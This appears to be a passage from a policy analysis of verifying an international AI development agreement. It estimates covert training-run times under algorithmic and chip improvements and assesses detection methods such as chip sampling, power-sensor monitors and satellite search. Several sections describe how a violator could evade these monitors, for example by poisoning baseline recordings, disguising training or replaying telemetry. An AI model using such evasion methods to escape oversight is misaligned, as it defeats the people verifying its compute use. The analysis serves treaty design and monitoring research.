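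Secrecy helps the partners most if the violator never gets the improvements. If secrecy only delays the improvements, the partners gain only as much time as the delay lasts. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year and a violator is always one year behind the leaders' methods. With 10,000 chips on the day the agreement starts, the violator would need almost five years to match what the leaders could do in 289 days. A year later it would need 289 days, and the margin would be gone after 15 months instead of three.

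An agreement that stopped most AI research would leave a violator fewer improvements to copy. Rahman's 1.5-fold rate is a guess at how fast algorithms would still improve under the MIRI draft. It could be too low if AI systems do much of the research, since McCandlish expects them to speed up algorithmic progress even without much larger training runs. A violator with a strong model from before the agreement could secretly use it for this research, but would have to split its hidden chips between research and training.

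### Improvements that only help large runs

The calculation also assumes that an improvement helps equally at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they could not test brought the total gain to about 76-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

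They think most of the difference comes from improvements that grow with the size of the run. When they trained both designs at several sizes, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. This and the other gains come to 3,360-fold when extrapolated to the training runs of 2023. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress might have brought only a 20-fold gain, or about 1.35-fold a year.

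This is reassuring about very small projects, but less so about the reference case. Even after two years of sixfold gains, the run would need 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 200 times as much as the 2023 runs to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. A violator with thousands of chips is therefore large enough to benefit from the improvements they identified.

The decline in training time could still slow later if the gains from better algorithms depend on the size of the run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only as long as the developer has enough computation to use them. A run to reach a fixed capability would then stop getting shorter once it became too small to benefit from the next improvement. Nobody has measured how long that shortest run would take, or whether it would be long enough to matter in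 practice.

The experiments were small, using models of at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI objects that the results for 2023 depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on scale could change over that range. It also notes that capabilities improved in the year before it wrote, even though training computation grew little. Better data would explain this more naturally than algorithms that need larger runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found that changes in how performance scales with computation had a negligible effect, though it relied only on fitting statistical models to past results.

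Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many algorithmic gains depend on scale but doubts that this matters much over short periods. In his invented example, a company triples its training computation from one year to the next. Matching the new model with the old methods would take about 3.3 times the computation the company used, while at the old scale the new methods would have given a 2.5-fold gain. The difference is modest because scale only tripled between the two models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues studied a period in which it grew enormously.

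Anthropic's disclosure is also evidence against strong scale dependence at the sizes relevant here. The company advanced the frontier with some models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP, after others had trained larger ones. In the example with a 180-day response, even cutting the rate from sixfold to 2.5-fold would extend the margin only from three months to about six.

### A fixed capability or a lead over others

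The analysis so far assumes that the violator is trying to reach a fixed level of capability. This fits dangers that depend on what the model can do regardless of what other models can do, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control. If the violator instead wants a lead over other countries, the capability it needs rises as they advance, so better algorithms don't necessarily bring it closer to its goal.

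In the formula from Ho and colleagues, b is the same for a covert project and an open project that use the same methods, so it cancels out and the difference in capability is k × ln(ratio of their computation). An improvement that reaches both projects therefore raises the capability of both and leaves the difference unchanged. For the 200-to-1 ratio in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the difference is about 0.9 points on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 1.05 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

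A 0.9-point lead may be shorter in time than the 200-to-1 ratio makes it seem. The best models had been gaining 0.55 points a year, so at that pace the covert project would be about 19 months behind. The same 0.9 points would be a longer lag if the agreement slowed the open projects, as Plan A intends.

During a pause, a violator whose methods kept improving sixfold a year would make up a 200-fold disadvantage in about three years. If they improved 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 13 years. A pause could therefore hold off a covert project for a decade, as Plan A is meant to, only if algorithmic progress nearly stopped too.

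### Scaling chips and restricting algorithms

Plan A relies on more chips rather than better algorithms because only algorithms spread to covert projects. Suppose the parties want their open projects to become ten times as powerful, measured as computation multiplied by efficiency. Installing ten times as many chips would not help a covert project, which would fall ten times further behind. Publishing algorithms that are ten times as efficient would help the covert project just as much as the open ones, cutting its 289-day run for a fixed capability to 29 days. The plan still requires developers to publish the ideas they use.

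backslashN worries that this argument fails if today's algorithms already make a small hidden stock dangerous. Plan A treats publication as safe because every cluster large enough to use the ideas is under monitoring. If most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough. Another commenter drew a narrower conclusion, that covert projects are easier than the plan assumed and a pause would have to be shorter.

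A covert project could also rediscover methods that the open projects have agreed not to use. Researchers remember what they were working on before a restriction began, and knowing that a method exists makes it easier to find.

Rediscovery might still be slow. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement that needs large runs can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers may not recognise it without using a lot of computation. Many other ideas look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones. A violator with 10,000 chips would have to choose between testing ideas at scale and starting its run. These obstacles are weakest for better training data, which accounted for most of the gain Patel and Han measured in small models.

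One critic of Plan A would restrict publication so that only researchers with security clearances could see advanced methods. Chinese officials would work inside American laboratories and American officials inside Chinese ones. Another participant in the debate, which the AI Futures Project opened, replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it secretly. The restriction would keep the algorithm from companies and smaller states, but governments are most able to hide 100,000 chips.

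Others would rather restrict chips and let algorithms improve more freely. One supporter of this variant, Plan A*, thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years. Fewer chips in the world would leave fewer to divert, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a shortage of computation would also slow algorithmic progress. Cutting the hidden stock from 10,000 chips to 1,000 would make the covert run ten times as long, but without that slowdown, algorithms improving sixfold a year would cancel the gain in 15 months.

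## How faster chips and lower-precision arithmetic shorten a covert run

Cutting the number of hidden chips helps the partners less if each chip can do more work. Three developments, often treated as one trend, increase what hidden chips can do. Newer chips perform more operations per second. Low-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, speeds up any chip with circuits for it. Better energy efficiency lets a violator fit the same capacity into a smaller, cooler building.

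A state that hid its chips before an agreement began gains only from low-precision arithmetic, because that mostly requires new software. To gain from the other two improvements, it has to divert new chips, which gives its partners in the agreement another chance to notice.

### Speed and power by chip

The table gives peak speeds in units of 10^15 FLOP per second, so the H100 scores about 1 in 16-bit arithmetic.

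| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1.0 | 2.0 | none | 1.3 kW |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 | 1.8 kW |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 1.9 kW |
| Nvidia Rubin (late 2026) | 4.0 | 17.5 | 35 | 2.5 kW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | 0.8 | integers only | none | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950 (2026) | – | 1.0 | 2.0 | – |

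The speeds for the H100 and Rubin come from Nvidia's specifications. The H100 data sheet lists speeds twice as high, which apply only when the chip can skip half of the multiplications. Ordinary training doesn't allow this. Epoch AI rates a GB200 at 2.53 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and also gives the B300's 4-bit speed. The other Blackwell speeds follow from the ratios between formats in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by Nvidia's researchers. The Huawei speeds come from a speech by the company's Eric Xu, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). The 910C speed in the table is the speed of a 384-chip system divided by 384.

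The power figures for the H100 and Blackwell are Epoch AI's per-server estimates divided by the number of chips in each server. Rubin's figure is higher partly because it covers the whole site. Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin chips into a 100-megawatt data centre, which is 2.5 kilowatts per chip.

Most of the recent gains in chip speed are at low precision. Between the H100 and Rubin, 16-bit speed rose fourfold in about four years and 8-bit speed almost ninefold. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, had expected Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, rather than four.

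Over the long run, hardware improves more slowly than algorithms. Epoch AI has published two estimates of how fast chips improve, excluding gains from lower precision. One is about 20% a year, and the other, in Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, is 36%. At 36% a year, a violator that kept replacing a fixed number of chips with newer ones would halve its training time every 2.3 years, while algorithms that improve sixfold a year would halve it in less than five months.

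Performance per dollar has grown somewhat faster. Epoch AI finds that it has risen 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval: 36% to 66%), in spurts that follow each new generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the total capacity of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a violator that could divert a constant share of new production would add 2.5 times as much capacity each year as it added the year before.

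### How training works with 8 or 4 bits

A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. In the usual 4-bit format, the values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, note that until recently 4-bit precision was good enough only for storing models.

Scaling factors make such coarse numbers usable. The chip groups the numbers into small blocks and stores one scaling factor for each block, chosen so that dividing by it turns the largest number in the block into 6. If the largest number is 0.03, the scaling factor is 0.005. Another number in the block, 0.011, then becomes 2.2, which the chip rounds to 2, representing 0.010. A third number, 0.001, becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero.

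Smaller blocks lose less precision, because one unusually large number makes the rounding coarser for fewer others. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 numbers with an 8-bit scaling factor for each block, plus one more factor for the whole table of numbers. MXFP4, an open standard, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scaling factors.

Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers. Each layer of the model needs three such multiplications per step: one to calculate the output, one to pass the error back to the previous layer, and one to work out how to adjust the parameters. In Nvidia's method, the chip rounds the inputs of all three to 4 bits but adds up the products in 32 bits. The master copy of the parameters also stays in 32 bits, because each step changes a parameter only slightly and coarse rounding would erase the change. Several other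 parts of the model stay in 16 or 32 bits, including the calculation of which earlier words matter for the next one.

Three further measures limit the damage from rounding:

- About 15% of the layers, mostly at the end of the model, stay in higher precision.
- The chip rounds some numbers at random. It rounds 2.2 down to 2 four times out of five and up to 3 otherwise, so the errors cancel out on average.
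- Before some multiplications, the software mixes the numbers in a reversible way that spreads out extreme values.

Eight-bit training works on the same principle but needs fewer precautions, because 256 values leave smaller rounding errors.

### Accuracy in large low-precision runs

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, made 8-bit training well known. DeepSeek used a separate scaling factor for each group of 128 intermediate results and each 128-by-128 block of parameters. In tests on two smaller models, 8-bit training kept the loss, a measure of error in predicting text, within 0.25% of its value with 16-bit training. In September 2025, Nvidia's researchers described 8-bit training as widely adopted and used DeepSeek's method as the baseline for their 4-bit experiment.

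In that experiment, researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, once in 8 bits and once in 4. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. It scored nearly the same as the 8-bit model on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% against 62.62%), and somewhat better in mathematics. It scored lower in coding (56.7% against 59.5%), but the researchers suspect that this difference could be noise.

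The run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than even the MIRI draft's limit. Nvidia has since completed a much larger 4-bit run. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active at a time, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifteenth of the reference run. Nvidia calls it the largest demonstration so far of stable training in its 4-bit format.

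To measure how much 4-bit training reduced accuracy, the team copied the model at three points in the run and continued training each copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit version's loss was less than 0.4% worse on average. The run became unstable late on, but switching to 16 bits didn't fix this, so low precision was probably not the cause.

Keeping some layers in higher precision appears essential. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best published techniques, but an 8-billion-parameter model still failed after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits. With 15% of the network in 16 bits, the same model finished training on a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% higher than in 16-bit training.

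Agrusa and colleagues also found that short tests are misleading. Weaker methods often looked better at first, and the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. A violator developing its own method would therefore need fairly long experiments, but it could instead use Nvidia's method, which Nvidia has published along with the software.

A model with a worse loss needs more training to reach the same quality. Nvidia compared its format with MXFP4 on an 8-billion-parameter model. The loss was about 1.5% worse than in 16 bits with Nvidia's format and about 2.5% worse with MXFP4, and the MXFP4 model needed 36% more text to close that one-point gap. If each percentage point requires that much more training, the 0.4% gap in the largest run is equivalent to about 13% more computation, which is small compared with the increase in speed.

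The extra computation needed could be much greater on Huawei's chips. The Ascend 950 supports MXFP4, and making up a gap of 2.5% would take a bit more than twice the computation, which would cancel the gain from moving from 8 bits to 4. This estimate is a crude extrapolation from one small model. Huawei plans a more precise 4-bit format of its own for the Ascend 960, due in late 2027.

### The reference run at lower precision

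Training in 8 bits would double the speed of 10,000 hidden H100s if their utilisation stayed at 40%, cutting the run from 289 days to 145. On 100,000 H100s, the run would take about 14 days instead of 29. The next table applies the same calculation to 10,000 chips of each type and gives the shortest time the specifications allow.

| 10,000 chips | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 289 days | 145 days | – |
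| GB200 | 116 days | 58 days | 29 days |
| B300 | 129 days | 64 days | 21 days |
| Rubin | 72 days | 17 days | 8 days |
| Ascend 910C | 370 days | – | – |
| Ascend 950 | – | 289 days | 145 days |

Real runs gain less, because low precision speeds up only the large multiplications. If s is the share of the original time that goes to everything else, and r is how much faster the multiplications become, then:

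speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / r)

If s, the share of the run's original time not spent on multiplications, is 20%, doubling the speed of the multiplications makes the whole run 1.67 times as fast, and 10,000 H100s need 173 days. On GB200s, where 4-bit multiplications are four times as fast as 16-bit ones, the whole run would be 2.5 times as fast and take 46 days, compared with 29 days if the whole run were four times as fast.

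DeepSeek's results suggest that the gain can be even smaller. The company reports that the main training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Each chip therefore averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, almost exactly what Meta achieved with 16-bit arithmetic for Llama 3 405B. This is 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak but only 17% of its 8-bit peak.

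The two runs are hard to compare directly because DeepSeek had slower connections between chips and used a mixture-of-experts model, which makes chips exchange more data. DeepSeek would presumably have been even slower in 16 bits. But a violator with improvised networking may also be limited by slow data exchange, and faster arithmetic doesn't reduce the time chips spend waiting for data.

The partners should still plan for 145 days. If detection and response together take 180 days, as in the earlier example, a violator that trained in 8 bits could finish 35 days before the response was complete, without adding any chips. But H100s can't speed up further by moving to 4 bits, because Nvidia first built 4-bit circuits into its later Blackwell chips.

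A violator with a stock of Huawei's 910C chips would gain even less. According to Tom's Hardware, the 910C handles 8-bit integers but not the 8-bit floating-point numbers that DeepSeek used. Researchers have trained language models with 8-bit integers, so the violator might also be able to, but would have less published experience to rely on.

The length of a covert run therefore depends on how new the chips are when a state hides them. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the H100 and its close relative, the H200, fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025. By then, buyers were spending almost $48 billion a quarter on GB200s and GB300s. A stock set aside today could easily consist of chips with 4-bit circuits, and 10,000 of those could finish the reference run in a month or two.

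### Diverting newer chips

Rubin will probably speed up training by less than its specifications imply. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a very large mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many chips as the GB200. Compared with the GB300, Rubin's specifications imply almost four times the speed in 8-bit arithmetic. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an independent analysis, puts the likely gain at 1.5 to 2 times for most work that hasn't been specially tuned, though it presents this as a hypothesis. At that gain, 10,000 Rubin chips would take 32 to 43 days to complete the reference run in 8-bit arithmetic, instead of 17.

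A state that relied on Huawei would have slower chips and fewer of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output is equivalent to 23 million. Hiding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would take 11% of Huawei's production for the year but only 0.4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's software is also less mature, so its chips probably achieve lower utilisation.

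Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each of the next two generations. If it does, 10,000 of the Ascend 970s due at the end of 2028 could finish the reference run in 72 days using 8-bit arithmetic. An agreement that halted chip development before then would keep the run at 289 days.

### The same capacity in a smaller building

A Rubin chip needs about twice as much power as an H100, but a hidden site using Rubin chips would draw less power overall because it would need far fewer of them. To finish the reference run in 29 days, a violator needs 100,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic, which draw almost 130 megawatts at the server power in the table. It could do the same with 10,000 GB200s using 4-bit arithmetic, which draw about 18 megawatts, or with 2,900 Rubin chips, which draw 7 megawatts and fit into 40 racks. Even if the Rubin chips achieved only half their expected speed,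 finishing in 29 days would take only about 14 megawatts.

According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the power needed for a given 16-bit speed has halved about every two years. Rubin seems to fall short of that trend. Four years after the H100, it performs only about twice as many 16-bit operations per watt, though about 4.5 times as many 8-bit operations. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, roughly double what the specifications in the table imply.

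### What counts as one H100

An agreement that limits hardware needs a rule for counting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that an agreement would define certain chips as AI chips and exclude the rest, as US export controls do. Counting the chips that qualify is simple, but it treats a Rubin chip and an H100 as equal. Converting them into H100-equivalents requires choosing an arithmetic precision at which to compare them.

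Dean uses a measure called Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The table compares this measure with three others.

| Chip | By 16-bit speed | By 8-bit speed | By speed × bits (best format) | By speed in the fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
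| GB200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Rubin | 4 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 18 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Ascend 950 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The MIRI draft's registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is based on 16-bit speed, so three Rubin chips could stay off the register. Using 4-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, they would need about nine months to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, compared with five years for sixteen H100s using 16-bit arithmetic. If the threshold were based on 8-bit speed, only one Rubin chip could stay unregistered, and it would need more than two years. If the threshold were 16 chips of any kind, sixteen Rubins could reach 10^24 FLOP in 52 days.

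A careless definition of the threshold could shorten a covert run much further. Wccftech reports that Nvidia has cut Rubin's speed for 8-bit integers to 18 × 10^15 operations per second for a rack of 72 chips. If the threshold used that measure, a Rubin chip would count as an eighth of an H100, so 126 of them would fit under the threshold and could reach the limit in a week.

Multiplying speed by bits has a subtler flaw. It counts four 4-bit operations as one 16-bit operation, although the four do nearly four times as much useful work in training. The last column avoids this by counting each chip at its fastest speed in any format that works for training. It is the safest measure for partners who want to know the shortest time a hidden stock of chips would need for a training run, but they would have to revise it whenever someone made training work in a new format.

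Regulators who limit the size of training runs must similarly choose whether to weight operations by their precision. A limit of 10^26 operations treats all precisions alike, which is roughly right because 4-bit training loses little accuracy. If the limit weighted operations by their bits, a developer could perform four times as many in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit and still comply.

The same conversions lower the earlier ceiling of 32,000 hidden H100s, which left the partners 90 days to detect and stop the reference run. The ceiling falls to 16,000 H100s if they train in 8 bits, and to about 900 Rubin chips if they train in 4 bits.

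## How long it takes to detect a covert run

These ceilings allow the partners 30 days to detect a violation and 60 to respond. Whether 30 days is realistic depends on how often someone looks for violations, how likely each look is to reveal one, and how long the analysis takes.

Suppose analysts review a site every 30 days, have a 50% chance of recognising a covert run each time, and need 10 days to confirm what they saw. If training starts at a random point between two reviews, the first review comes after 15 days on average. Recognition takes two reviews on average, which adds another 30 days, and the 10 days of analysis bring the mean delay to 55 days. If p is the chance of recognition per review, then:

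mean delay = interval × (1/p − 1/2) + analysis time

| Interval between reviews | Chance of recognition | Analysis | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 10 days | 55 days |
| 15 days | 50% | 10 days | 33 days |
| 1 day | 50% | 10 days | 12 days |
| 30 days | 90% | 10 days | 28 days |
| 30 days | 10% | 10 days | 295 days |

With a monthly review, analysts get at most one chance to spot the 29-day run on 100,000 chips, so they miss it at least half the time. The 289-day run on 10,000 chips looks much riskier for the violator. If the response takes 60 days, the analysts have until day 219 to spot the run, which gives them at least seven reviews. The chance of missing it in all seven is below 1%.

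That figure is right only if the reviews are independent of each other. Analysts who miss a site in March because its cooling equipment looks like a supermarket's will probably miss it in April for the same reason. In the extreme case, they recognise half of all hidden sites in the first review and never recognise the rest, so the first review has a 50% chance of success and the next six add nothing. A different kind of evidence, such as a tip from an employee, would help more than another photograph.

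### Forbidden training on known chips

If a violator uses chips that it has declared, the partners already know where the chips are and only have to find out what they have been used for.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could do this by checking a small sample of chips. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The scheme has four steps:

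1. At random moments, about once every ten days, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory. It then stores a hash, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would produce.
2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of all AI chips. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
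4. For each hash, the owner has to produce the record of a run that leads to those weights. Inspectors repeat short stretches of that run, on computers both sides trust, to check that the record is genuine.

The weights have to be copied at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. An owner who has trained a forbidden model must reveal it, forge a record or refuse to cooperate, and Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt.

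Sampling works because a large run uses so many chips that inspectors need to find only one of them. If q is the share of all chips that took part in the run, w the chance that such a chip stored a hash during it, and p the desired chance of catching the run, the number of chips to inspect is:

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × w)

The next table gives Shavit's results for a world with 10 million H100s, where inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. The last column uses his assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

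| Size of the run | Chips to inspect each year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 2.4 million | 2,430 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 299,000 | 299 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 77,000 | 77 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 6,000 | 6 |

For the reference run and today's 20 million leading chips, the formula gives about 1,270 inspections every 30 days, which would take 15 inspectors. A treaty with a low threshold would need far more inspectors. Faster chips also make sampling harder, because a run involves fewer of them. With chips three times as fast as the H100, Shavit estimates that catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

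Detecting a run within 30 days of its end is too late to stop it. The run on 100,000 chips could finish on day 29 and be detected on day 59. To catch a run in progress, the time between inspections has to be shorter than the run. Shavit suggests sampling continuously and aiming to detect runs that have used only a fraction of the forbidden amount of computation.

Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, almost every hash the reference run leaves would prove a violation, because the run passes that limit within three days on 10,000 chips and within hours on 100,000. If inspectors checked 42 chips a day instead of 1,270 in a monthly round, they would have an even chance of finding such a hash by about day 10 for a violator using 100,000 chips, and by about day 46 for one using 10,000. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, no hash would prove a violation until the run was over.

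Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer raises the violator's chance of avoiding the sample by less than 5%, since the longer run gives inspectors more opportunities to check each chip. A short run can still be the better choice for a violator that only needs to finish before the response.

The scheme isn't ready for use. Its weakest part is the check on training records, because researchers have already forged records that passed an earlier version of the test. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features, and owners may not be able to add them. Shavit also found no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt from the logging.

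### Monitoring chips continuously

Instruments that monitor chips continuously could cut the time between observations from weeks to seconds. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering prompts, and fitted a statistical model to the recordings. The resulting monitor raises an alarm when the current no longer resembles these permitted uses, so it needs no examples of forbidden training.

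Kimpson then hid short episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside ordinary work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

A false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable on one chip, but the same rate across 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them, since a large run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, but they would still have to investigate the rest. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but proves nothing by itself. With instruments this fast, almost all of the remaining delay comes from analysis.

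An operator could also make the monitor miss training by running some while inspectors record what permitted work looks like. Kimpson used 340 five-second stretches of permitted work to set the alarm threshold. When he added 18 stretches of training, the monitor missed every window of the best-hidden training and raised no extra alarms that would have warned inspectors of the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and later test the monitor with training they know about.

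Another approach uses examples to teach a classifier to recognise training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports separating training from other work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings from one H200. The most effective disguise tested mixed small training updates with ordinary use of the model, and the classifier caught it only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power when a chip updates the model's parameters raised detection to at least 98%.

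The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28–69%. If disguising a large run slowed it by the same proportion, the 29-day run would take between 40 and 94 days, and the 289-day run between 13 months and two and a half years. Even sensors that detect nothing can help the partners, because a violator has to train more slowly to evade detection.

Chips already report their power use, temperature and memory activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), by Rahman and Tajdari, describes a classifier that reads nine of these measurements once a second without slowing the chip. Its accuracy was about 98%, but it detected training under the hardest disguise only 43% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp point out a more basic weakness: the operator controls the software that reports the measurements and could replay old ones.

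A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install than a sensor on every chip, but slower to detect a run. In simulations from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the meter detected 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour and 75% within six hours. For almost all the runs still undetected after a day, the evidence did not build up over time, so the test would probably never have raised an alarm. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the pattern that the test relies on.

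A site's total energy use is less informative. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, derives an upper limit on hidden computation from a site's power record. The limit is loose against a determined operator unless inspectors can also repeat the declared work.

Inspectors could also monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that store a hash of all this data, so that auditors can later demand the originals. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't directly prevent covert training. It does make the finished model harder to remove, which matters if the partners' deadline is the moment the weights leave the site. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines such devices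 with repeating the declared work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* invites critics to attack the design on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

Continuous monitoring is therefore promising but not ready. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stated that such classifiers had not been shown to be accurate against deliberate evasion. The experiments since then have begun to provide that evidence, but the two with external sensors used one chip each, and the building-meter test used simulated data. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade monitoring on or near the chips until researchers make substantial progress. If the methods work on whole clusters, the detection delay at a declared site could fall to a few days, most of it spent investigating alarms.

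### Finding a site nobody declared

Better monitoring of declared chips gives a violator more reason to use hidden ones. The partners must first notice the building that houses them, which is much harder if it is small. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what outsiders could see at sites of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide at least this large |
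|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building this small | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Between about 1,300 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a shipping container | 10,000–30,000 |

The best evidence on recognising data centres comes from a program Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to find them in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show that small ones always escape detection, and Koopmanschap and Barten think intelligence agencies may do better. But the sites in the sample were not deliberately hidden, and ones that are may be harder to find.

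A 10-megawatt threshold is also less reassuring for the newest chips than for the H100. The 2,900 Rubin chips that could finish the reference run in 29 days with 4-bit arithmetic would draw only 7 megawatts, so a violator could complete the run that quickly at a site smaller than any that Clymer's program found.

Public records can help find sites that satellites miss. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate 15% of the world's leading AI chips. The other 85% aren't necessarily hard to find, since Epoch AI looked only for the largest and most visible sites. But an inspectorate that started from public information would still have to find most of the chips.

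A state can remove many of the signs of a hidden site. It can generate its own electricity, so that nothing unusual appears in utility records, and refuse permission for surveillance flights. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Seismic sensors might pick up underground cooling equipment, but only if someone places them near a site already under suspicion. For these reasons, Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a hidden site even as large as the bigger stock in the reference case.

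None of this evidence measures how long detection takes. Clymer's results are about the chance of recognising a site in an image, and Epoch AI's figure is the share of chips that researchers have located so far. To estimate the detection delay, the partners would also need to know how long it takes before an analyst looks at the right building. They could test this by building or converting several sites without telling the search team, and recording how many days the team takes to find each one.

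### Insiders and intelligence

People who work on a covert project can reveal it at any stage. Baker and colleagues discuss whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work as three separate ways to verify an agreement. Governments could start using these sooner than the technical methods, because they need little new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods for checking a ban on research, including whistleblowers and search warrants, and warns that some aren't ready for use.

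There are no good estimates of how soon an insider would come forward, but a simple example shows how much the length of the project matters. Suppose 200 people know what a project is for, and each has a 1% chance per year of telling the partners. The first tip would come after six months on average. The chance of a tip is about 15% during the 29-day run and 80% during the 289-day run. If the same people know the purpose from the start, the chance is about 63% during 180 days of preparation, so for the fast run, most of the risk of a tip comes before training begins.

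These numbers would be much lower for a military programme whose staff live on a guarded base, and higher for a project that recruited from commercial laboratories. The partners would also have to check the tip. This might take days if the tip named a building, because satellite analysts could examine that site instead of searching a whole country, but a vague tip could take months to confirm.

### How long smuggled chips stay hidden

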